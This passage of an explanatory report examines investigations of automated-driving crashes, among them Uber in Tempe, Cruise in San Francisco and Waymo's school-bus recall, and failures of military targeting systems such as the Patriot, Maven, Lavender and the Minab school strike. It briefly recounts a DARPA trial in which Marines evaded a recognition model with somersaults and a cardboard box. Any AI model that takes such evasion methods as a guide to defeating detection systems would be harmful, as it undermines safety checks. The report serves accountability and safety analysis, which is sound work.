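According to Mengesha, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws requiring reports of AI incidents as of May 2026. The EU's rules cover high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but the authorities don't have to combine or publish the reports. The two state laws apply to a handful of leading AI developers and cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, so they normally wouldn't cover a misread scan or a wrongful arrest.

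## Investigations of automated-driving failures

Automated cars store sensor data, the software's classifications and the car's speed many times a second. Investigators can use these records to replay a crash and work out which step went wrong, whereas fault reports often leave the cause of an injury in doubt. Two US agencies do most of this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents, determines a probable cause and recommends changes, but can't order them. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, looks for defects and can make a manufacturer recall its vehicles.

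### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. The software was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car's records appear in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

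| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
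| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. It based its predictions on an object's type and earlier positions, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which were the evidence that she was crossing the road. It then treated her as stationary or assumed that she would travel along her lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally does.

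Uber's designers had also not included crossing the road among the goals the software could assign to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only from the movement of someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and their training covered it.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for a second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the cars brake violently. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but she received no alert to take over. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the software would only sound an alarm and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to make the collision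 less severe.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved her. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the software took 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been about 23 mph.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The braking system prevented the collision in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre got similar results on a track with a dummy and a real car.

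The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the woman or at least hit her more slowly.

Uber had made the operator less likely to pay attention. Each test car carried two employees until the autumn of 2017, when Uber removed the second so that it could run more cars. A camera filmed the remaining operator, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber's test division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or formal safety plan.

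NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with the woman's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. This ranking is debatable because Uber had designed a system that relied on one person's constant attention, and people who supervise automation are known to lose focus. By law, NTSB investigations don't assign blame, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

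### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco crossed a road against the signal. She walked through the lane of an empty Cruise robotaxi and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact threw her in front of the robotaxi, which ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

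*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports commissioned by Cruise. The robotaxi had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for the possibility that the two might collide. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The car would have avoided her completely if it had braked immediately, but it sped up slightly and began braking hard only at about the moment of impact.

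Many human drivers would have hit the woman too. Exponent, the engineering firm that wrote one of the reports, cites research in which most drivers take up to 1.5 seconds to respond to an obvious hazard straight ahead, and 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night. A driver who reacted only when she entered the lane would have been too late, but one who started to brake on seeing the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the second impact, might have stopped or at least slowed down.

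The car's behaviour after the impact is harder to excuse. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent identified three errors. The software failed to locate the woman, registered contact with the wrong part of the car and misjudged the car's position. It classified the crash as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over out of traffic after one. That rule makes sense after a scrape with another vehicle, but here the car stood still for about a twentieth of a second and then set off again with the woman underneath.

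Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. It stopped only because the woman's body made a wheel spin, which the software registered as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the failure was a functional insufficiency in ISO's sense. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving again.

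Cruise then failed to tell regulators clearly what had happened. In January 2024 it released the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report on this, with Exponent's analysis attached (Cruise, 2024). By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, including some who briefed officials that day. Those who gave the briefings planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, and did not mention it themselves. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later.

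Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead regulators, but it had not interviewed them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Investigators of driverless cars depend heavily on data and explanations from the companies, so such an omission can distort their findings as well as delay them.

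### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus but then drove around its front, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

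According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour in a group of similar cases to a conflict between two rules. The cars had long been programmed to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

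All 3,067 cars with the software had the defect. Waymo updated them between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December to record the completed repair. It knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions linked to the behaviour.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted more cases. Before the recall, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo about 19 incidents the district had documented. The district's count had reached 23 by late January 2026, according to Education Week (2026), and a district spokesperson said the violations had continued after the recall.

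At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent remote staff a question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Repairing the fault that stopped cars from giving way to school buses would not have corrected the agent's mistake. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

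On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the repair. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents.

The later incidents show that the repair did not solve the whole problem, but their timing alone doesn't prove that it failed. Waymo had deployed the faulty release widely for about nine weeks before it finished the repair, and roughly 36 school weeks passed between then and the new inquiry. If its cars had illegally passed ten buses a week before the repair and three a week afterwards, there would have been 90 incidents before and 108 after, even though the repair had cut the weekly rate by 70 percent. Growth in Waymo's mileage, or more cameras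 on buses, would raise the later count further.

### A child in Santa Monica and a power cut

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries.

Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If so, the car reacted very well. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough before the child appeared, given the school, the crossing guard and the other children nearby. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car travelling at 10 mph needs about a third of the distance it needs at 17 mph.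 Even a car that reacts faster than any person can be going too fast. NHTSA is also examining what the car did after the impact.

A month earlier, on 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets and blocked traffic. Waymo said that its software treats an unlit signal as a four-way stop, and that its cars had passed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, and so many requests came in at once that the replies were slow.

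A fleet can need many more staff in such an emergency than on an ordinary day. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each answer takes a minute. Nine people could handle the requests. If a power cut made every car ask once every ten minutes, the company would need 100 people. Cars waiting for help could block an ambulance even if none of them had made a dangerous mistake.

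### Avride and Tesla

NHTSA opened an inquiry into Avride, a smaller robotaxi company, in May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes, many of them in Dallas and some in Austin. According to The Machine Record, the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to stop for slow or stationary ones, and hit objects that partly blocked their lane. One person had a minor injury. All the cars had a safety monitor in the driver's seat, so in each crash the monitor either failed to correct the software's error or didn't have time. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software might change lanes or merge without leaving a safe distance. The company said its cars were crashing less often per mile than before.

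Most of the inquiries into Tesla concern cars whose driver is supposed to be watching the road. In October 2024 NHTSA began to investigate four crashes in which Teslas using Full Self-Driving had entered areas where conditions such as sun glare, fog or dust reduced visibility. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. A second inquiry, opened in October 2025, followed 58 reports of traffic violations, such as driving through red lights or into oncoming lanes. Both started as preliminary evaluations, in which NHTSA decides whether the evidence justifies a fuller engineering analysis.

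A newer case about Tesla's robotaxis is at an earlier stage. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition, supported by three videos, that the agency received in September. On 9 October NHTSA opened a review to decide whether to grant it. The agency has not found that the cars have a defect.

### How these failures differ from human ones

In testimony to the US Senate after the Tempe crash, the NTSB gave impairment, distraction and fatigue as examples of the human errors behind most road deaths. Software isn't subject to impairment from alcohol or to fatigue, and in these cases it usually detected the people and vehicles around it. It more often made mistakes in predicting what they would do next. In June 2022, for example, a Cruise robotaxi stopped halfway through a left turn because it had predicted that an oncoming car would turn. The other car,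 which IEEE Spectrum notes was going too fast to make that turn, drove straight on and hit the robotaxi, injuring people in both vehicles.

Developers often attribute such failures to the rarity of the scene, which is fair for the Cruise dragging, where another vehicle threw a pedestrian in front of the Cruise car. Some Cruise employees considered it unrealistic to expect the car to track her through that collision. But school buses stop for children every school day, and people often cross roads in the wrong place. The software failed in those scenes because of how its designers had combined ordinary rules and predictions, so more miles of driving would not necessarily have prepared it for them.

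Human drivers also behave badly after a collision, as the Nissan's driver did by fleeing, but a driver who stays can get out and look under the car. Cruise's software had no equivalent check, and the remote staff who might have provided one connected too late. Waymo's remote staff gave a wrong answer in Austin and fell behind with their answers in San Francisco. A company that relies on remote staff as a safeguard therefore needs to test how quickly and accurately they respond, including when many cars need help at once.

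Unlike a tired driver's mistake, the defect in Waymo's August release was a common-cause failure that affected more than 3,000 cars. Shared software also makes repairs easier. Waymo updated the whole fleet in 12 days, faster than anyone could correct a bad habit in 3,000 human drivers.

### What an investigation proves

An investigation can provide strong evidence about causes because investigators can replay an event with one condition changed. Uber replayed the Tempe crash in simulation with software from six months later. The newer software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that the old prediction method contributed to her death, although Uber ran the simulation itself and already knew what the software had to detect.

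Replaying a crash rarely identifies a single cause, because any of several changes could have prevented it. Exponent declined to name a single root cause for the Cruise crash for this reason. The cause that a report lists first often depends on the investigators' role. A defects regulator looks for something a manufacturer can repair, while the NTSB can also criticise a state government.

An investigation of a single crash can't show how often such crashes happen. Agencies choose cases because something went wrong, and a reconstruction of the Tempe crash would look the same whether similar failures occurred once in a million miles or once in a billion. But if every car has the same software, knowing the mechanism makes it reasonable to expect more cases. NHTSA concluded from Waymo's mileage, by then more than 100 million miles, that the Atlanta incident was probably not the first of its kind.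 It could not calculate a rate without knowing how many stopped school buses the cars had encountered.

A low crash rate doesn't rule out the fault under investigation either. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. That can be true even if the cars pass stopped school buses more often than people do. If children are rarely in the way when a car passes, any added injuries could take years to show up in the crash rate.

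A serious defect can be hard to detect from a crash count. Regulators could not have learned from Cruise's count of pedestrian injuries that the car could drive off with someone underneath it. According to Quinn Emanuel, the October 2023 crash was the first in more than five million miles in which a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian. At the benchmark rate for Waymo's cities, human drivers would have had between one and two such crashes over that distance. The comparison is rough, and with only one crash, Cruise's true rate could have been anywhere from a small fraction of the human rate to about three times that rate.

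## Weapons and targeting: accident inquiries and a few published tests

Armed forces also investigate their mistakes, but they often keep the findings secret and seldom publish tests of their software. The public evidence on targeting systems that use machine learning is mostly a few inquiries, some test figures that reached journalists, and accounts from unnamed officials. None of it gives a reliable error rate for a system in use.

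### Weapons that fire and software that advises

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Decision-support software only suggests targets, and a person decides whether to strike. Some weapons, such as the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, can work either way. In automatic mode the computer fires unless the operator stops it, and in manual mode the operator decides whether to fire.

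Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the distinction "pretty superficial in practice". In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she argues that people under the pressure of war tend to approve whatever the software recommends. In experiments, people accept a lot of wrong advice from machines, though they reject some. But even a careless reviewer takes some time over each target, which limits how many strikes a faulty system can cause before somebody notices.

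### Why the accidents are hard to count

Armed forces seldom publish how often they use targeting software or how often it is wrong. Project Maven is the Pentagon's main programme for AI in targeting. Shabibi (2026) says in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, that the Pentagon still keeps secret how many strikes in Iraq and Syria used Maven's algorithms.

In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore an arm off a third. The survivor says they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, Maven still detected the vehicle correctly, but people drew the wrong conclusion about who was in it. In a test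 of the detector alone, the case would count as a success.

An enemy also tries to make the software fail. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them. A test on vehicles parked in the open would not measure this effect, and the share found could change as soon as the enemy changed its camouflage.

A total of civilian deaths in war includes both deaths from mistaken targeting and deaths that commanders expected. The law of war forbids attacks that commanders expect to cause excessive civilian harm relative to the military advantage, so it allows some attacks that they expect to kill civilians. According to Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails*, the United States considers a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful to be enough. An inquiry could therefore find a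 strike lawful even though it hit the wrong building.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot

Accidents with older, rule-based systems are better documented. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system displayed radar and other data to the crew. The law professor Crootof (2026) says in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that Aegis wrongly labelled the airliner with a fighter jet's icon. She considers automation bias a primary cause, because the crew fired despite data that contradicted the icon.

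The US Navy's own inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed and had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but that members of the crew misread the data and told their captain it was descending towards the ship. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, likewise says that investigations blamed overwhelmed personnel. On Crootof's account, by contrast, a better display might have prevented the deaths. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner was destroyed only about seven minutes after take-off.

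Patriot missile batteries killed three allied airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 22 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the soldiers fired in self-defence. The Tornado's signal identifying it as friendly did not reach the battery, and the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had poor information about what else was in the sky. Less than two weeks later, another battery classified an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The operator accepted the computer's recommendation without checking it against his other information, and the pilot died.

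The army had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in the first 30 days there were 41,000 aircraft flights and nine ballistic missile attacks that the Patriot might have had to counter. If every flight had come within range of a battery and the system had misclassified one in 1,000 as a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms for nine real attacks. As with gun scanners in schools, most alarms would have been false because real attacks were so rare.

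The army later required crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, but they still usually fire at ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. The Patriot had classified the two lost jets as missiles of those types. Because the new rule depends on the system's classification, it alone would not have protected either jet.

These problems would also affect a learned system, but investigators would find a misclassification harder to explain because a learned classifier has no written criteria to examine. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss could examine the Patriot's written criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, and it found them very broad. A learned classifier also depends on its training data, and Arthur Holland Michel, a UN researcher quoted by Brookings, argues that a battlefield will always be more varied than any data used to train and test a system.

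### How much damage a weapon can do before someone stops it

Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. His influential *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) compares weapons by the damage they could do before a person regains control. That damage depends on how fast the weapon attacks, how long a person takes to intervene, and how much harm each attack does.

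Suppose a recognition program misclassifies buses as military trucks. A person who has to approve each strike may approve one on a bus, see the result and stop. An autonomous weapon that attacks every two minutes can hit 15 buses if nobody notices the error for half an hour, and 100 such weapons running the same program in the same conditions can hit 1,500. Scharre warns that a weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and that others of its type could fail at the same time. An autonomous weapon could therefore make fewer errors than people on average and still be more likely to cause a catastrophe.

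Designers can limit the damage by giving a weapon few missiles, a small area to operate in and a short time before it shuts down. These limits suit a drone that hunts tanks better than a missile defence, which may need to fire many times in a few minutes. The Patriot deaths suggest that a person in the loop is a weaker safeguard than the example implies. An operator approved the shot at the F/A-18, even though the army already knew that a Patriot had shot down a Tornado.

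The argument also applies to decision-support software if people approve its suggestions quickly and learn the results slowly. A person who approves 50 strikes before receiving the first damage report can make the same mistake 50 times.

### Figures for Maven, Lavender and a test with Marines

The best-known figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

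The figures don't separate missed objects from false alarms, and they predate large improvements in image models. They also describe only one step in the process, so they don't mean that 40 percent of strikes hit the wrong thing. In the same Bloomberg report, a targeting officer estimated that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. In the worst case, if 40 percent of the targets were wrong and he corrected none of them, he would approve 32 wrong targets an hour with Maven. Without Maven, at the analysts' error rate, he would approve about five.

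Newer figures are scarce. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! in 2026 that the baseline accuracy of such systems is 30 to 60 percent, which she considers little different from indiscriminate targeting. She did not name a system or a test, and her range is the same as in the 2024 figures. According to Crootof, Anthropic told the Pentagon that its language model, Claude, was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The warning deserves some weight because a supplier has little reason to understate what its product can do, but it included no error rate.

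In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported that Lavender, an Israeli system, scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. Intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told the magazine that staff had checked a random sample of several hundred and found that about 10 percent had been marked wrongly. Some of these were police officers, civil defence workers or relatives of militants, whose patterns of communication resembled those of militants. The officers also said that a reviewer might spend 20 seconds on a person, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

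The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the system or the sample.

If the officers are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly on the list. That is roughly one in 600 of the non-militants in a population of about 2.2 million. A developer could truthfully report a false-positive rate below 0.2 percent, although one in ten people on the list was there wrongly. The 10 percent error rate is also uncertain. If staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the true rate could be from 7 to 14 percent. It could be higher if the checkers relied on the same faulty intelligence as the software.

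Crootof describes a trial by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in which eight Marines tried to get past a system trained to recognise Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree. The system detected none of them. With so few people, the result is compatible with a miss rate as low as about 70 percent, and Marines who shared a trick were not independent tests of the system. But they got past it simply by moving or looking unlike the people in the training data, without the kind of mathematical attack that researchers use against image models in laboratories.

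### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

The building had once been part of that base. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down, and the site gained three entrances for the public. The yard also acquired markings for a sports pitch, and the walls got a coat of blue and pink paint. These changes were visible in satellite images, and the school had been online for years, but the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still listed the building as part of the military site.

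At least one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 with a digital tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who planned strikes. Staff reviewed the building several more times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

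Three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored the planning software's repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, reportedly used the old DIA entry to set the coordinates without checking it against recent images. The Decoder reports that there was an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but that it's unclear whether anyone used it.

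The missiles struck during morning lessons, when between 170 and 264 pupils were in the school. After the first one hit, the head teacher reportedly moved children into a prayer room and called their parents. The second missile hit that room, and a third probably landed nearby. Nobody has said publicly whether officers could have stopped the later missiles, or whether they knew what the first had hit.

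The death toll is also disputed. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

| Where the figure appears | Deaths |
|---|---|
| O'Connor | 156, including 120 children |
| UN mission, in EconoTimes | 157 |
| Just Security | At least 165 |
| Livingstone, from UN and Iranian officials | At least 168, more than 100 of them under 12 |
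| Crootof | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media, in The New Arab | 182 (168 children and 14 teachers) |

The number 168 appears once as the total and once as the number of children, so someone may have mislabelled the same figure.

Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages of the military's damage assessment pointed within a week to American responsibility for hitting the school. Commanders did not order the usual third stage, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation by a general from outside Central Command had replaced it. The general's findings reached Central Command in April. The official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. President Trump said in July that he didn't think there could be a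 conclusive report, and the Pentagon had still not released the findings as of 26 November.

### Rival explanations

Officials first blamed people, telling *The New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime" (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Albergotti (2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike, sources say*) reached the same view after interviewing former officers and people familiar with the campaign, who believed that the compound had been on a list people had compiled over decades and that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt it.

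Bloomberg's account in September gave software a larger role. Officials familiar with the investigation described a chain of failures that included the outdated intelligence, compressed schedules and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus accepted that AI helped with targeting but said he believed a human had made the final decision.

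Palantir, which makes the current version of Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Claude was part of Maven at the time, but accounts of its role differ. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helps to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets.

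These accounts can be reconciled. Maven could have recommended the school because a human-maintained database listed it as a naval building. The software would then have worked as designed on a false entry, so Palantir could be right that it did not malfunction and Bloomberg could be right that reliance on it contributed. Just Security suggests that such a tool may have "laundered" the old classification by making it look like a new finding. Investigators would need Maven's logs to test this, which might record whether the screen displayed the age of the intelligence, how highly the software ranked the site and how long anyone looked at it.

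Lack of time is only a partial excuse. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds, but planners had chosen fixed sites like this one in advance. Albergotti says that human reviewers normally check such targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If a proper check takes half an hour, 1,000 checks take 500 hours, which a team with 11 people on duty at all times could finish in two days. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

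Crootof blames this process rather than AI. The Pentagon had adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm in 2022 and hired about 166 people to carry it out, but under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth it eliminated their posts and abandoned the policies. Her explanation fits the ignored warnings well, although nobody has shown that those staff would have caught this entry. She also accepts that AI can magnify an error by letting an operator attack more targets.

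Khlaaf is more suspicious of the software and of those who deploy it. She said the cause at Minab remained unclear, and argued that AI makes it easier to avoid responsibility because outsiders can't trace whether a recommendation came from a machine. Her example from Gaza shows that human review can work. A language model translated the Arabic word for "payment" as "payload" in an intercepted conversation. The error put people on a target list, but someone caught it.

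Calling the strike an accident does not settle whether it was lawful. Human Rights Watch (2026) says the findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", because the military failed to take feasible precautions. The UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Just Security thought a war-crimes case was unlikely to succeed without evidence of intent, but its article came out before CNN reported the ignored warnings. Those warnings were about old intelligence, and CNN's sources did not say anyone had told commanders the building was a school.

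### The human record and the case for AI

People made the same kinds of mistakes long before they had machine-learning software. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners relied on an outdated map. Crootof says that operators in two strikes in Afghanistan interpreted ambiguous information as confirmation that they had found a legitimate target. The first, in 2015, hit a medical facility and killed at least 42 people. The second, in 2021, killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

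She also cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which attributed half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. This is the closest available figure to a human baseline, but the study doesn't count the targets that people identified correctly, so it can't show whether Maven is better or worse than the people it assists. It does show that better identification could prevent many deaths.

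Supporters of AI argue that it could have prevented the Minab strike. Albergotti points out that software can search far more information than people can, and that even a list of Iranian businesses included the school. Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public maps and send discrepancies to a person. Maven's 60 percent is a poor guide to how well this would work, because checking maps is a different task from recognising a tank through fog. Analysts could also handle many false alarms. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, so if the software wrongly flagged 5 percent of them, analysts would have about 650 extra cases, or 17 a day.

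But the planning system already had warnings, which officers reportedly bypassed. Another alert would help only if commanders had to resolve it before they could approve the strike. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, so they don't get them. He also warned that AI that merely copies existing procedures can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions.

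Faster targeting can also cancel out an improvement in accuracy. If misidentification causes half of all incidents and software prevents 60 percent of those, incidents per strike fall by 30 percent. But if the same software lets a force carry out three times as many strikes, total incidents more than double. Faster strikes might save lives if they shortened a war, but the war on Iran was still going on in late November, months after Central Command's chief reportedly said the target list was mostly exhausted.

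The little evidence from practice is not encouraging. Shabibi examined American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. The comparison can't show that Maven caused the increase, because the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes there earlier in 2017, which could have increased civilian harm regardless of the software.

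The Pentagon could learn more without live fire by having analysts check a random sample of entries in the target database against current images, then see which errors the software had flagged. If 2 of 1,000 sampled entries were wrong, a list of 13,000 targets would contain an estimated 26 errors, with an upper bound of about 82 at 95 percent confidence.
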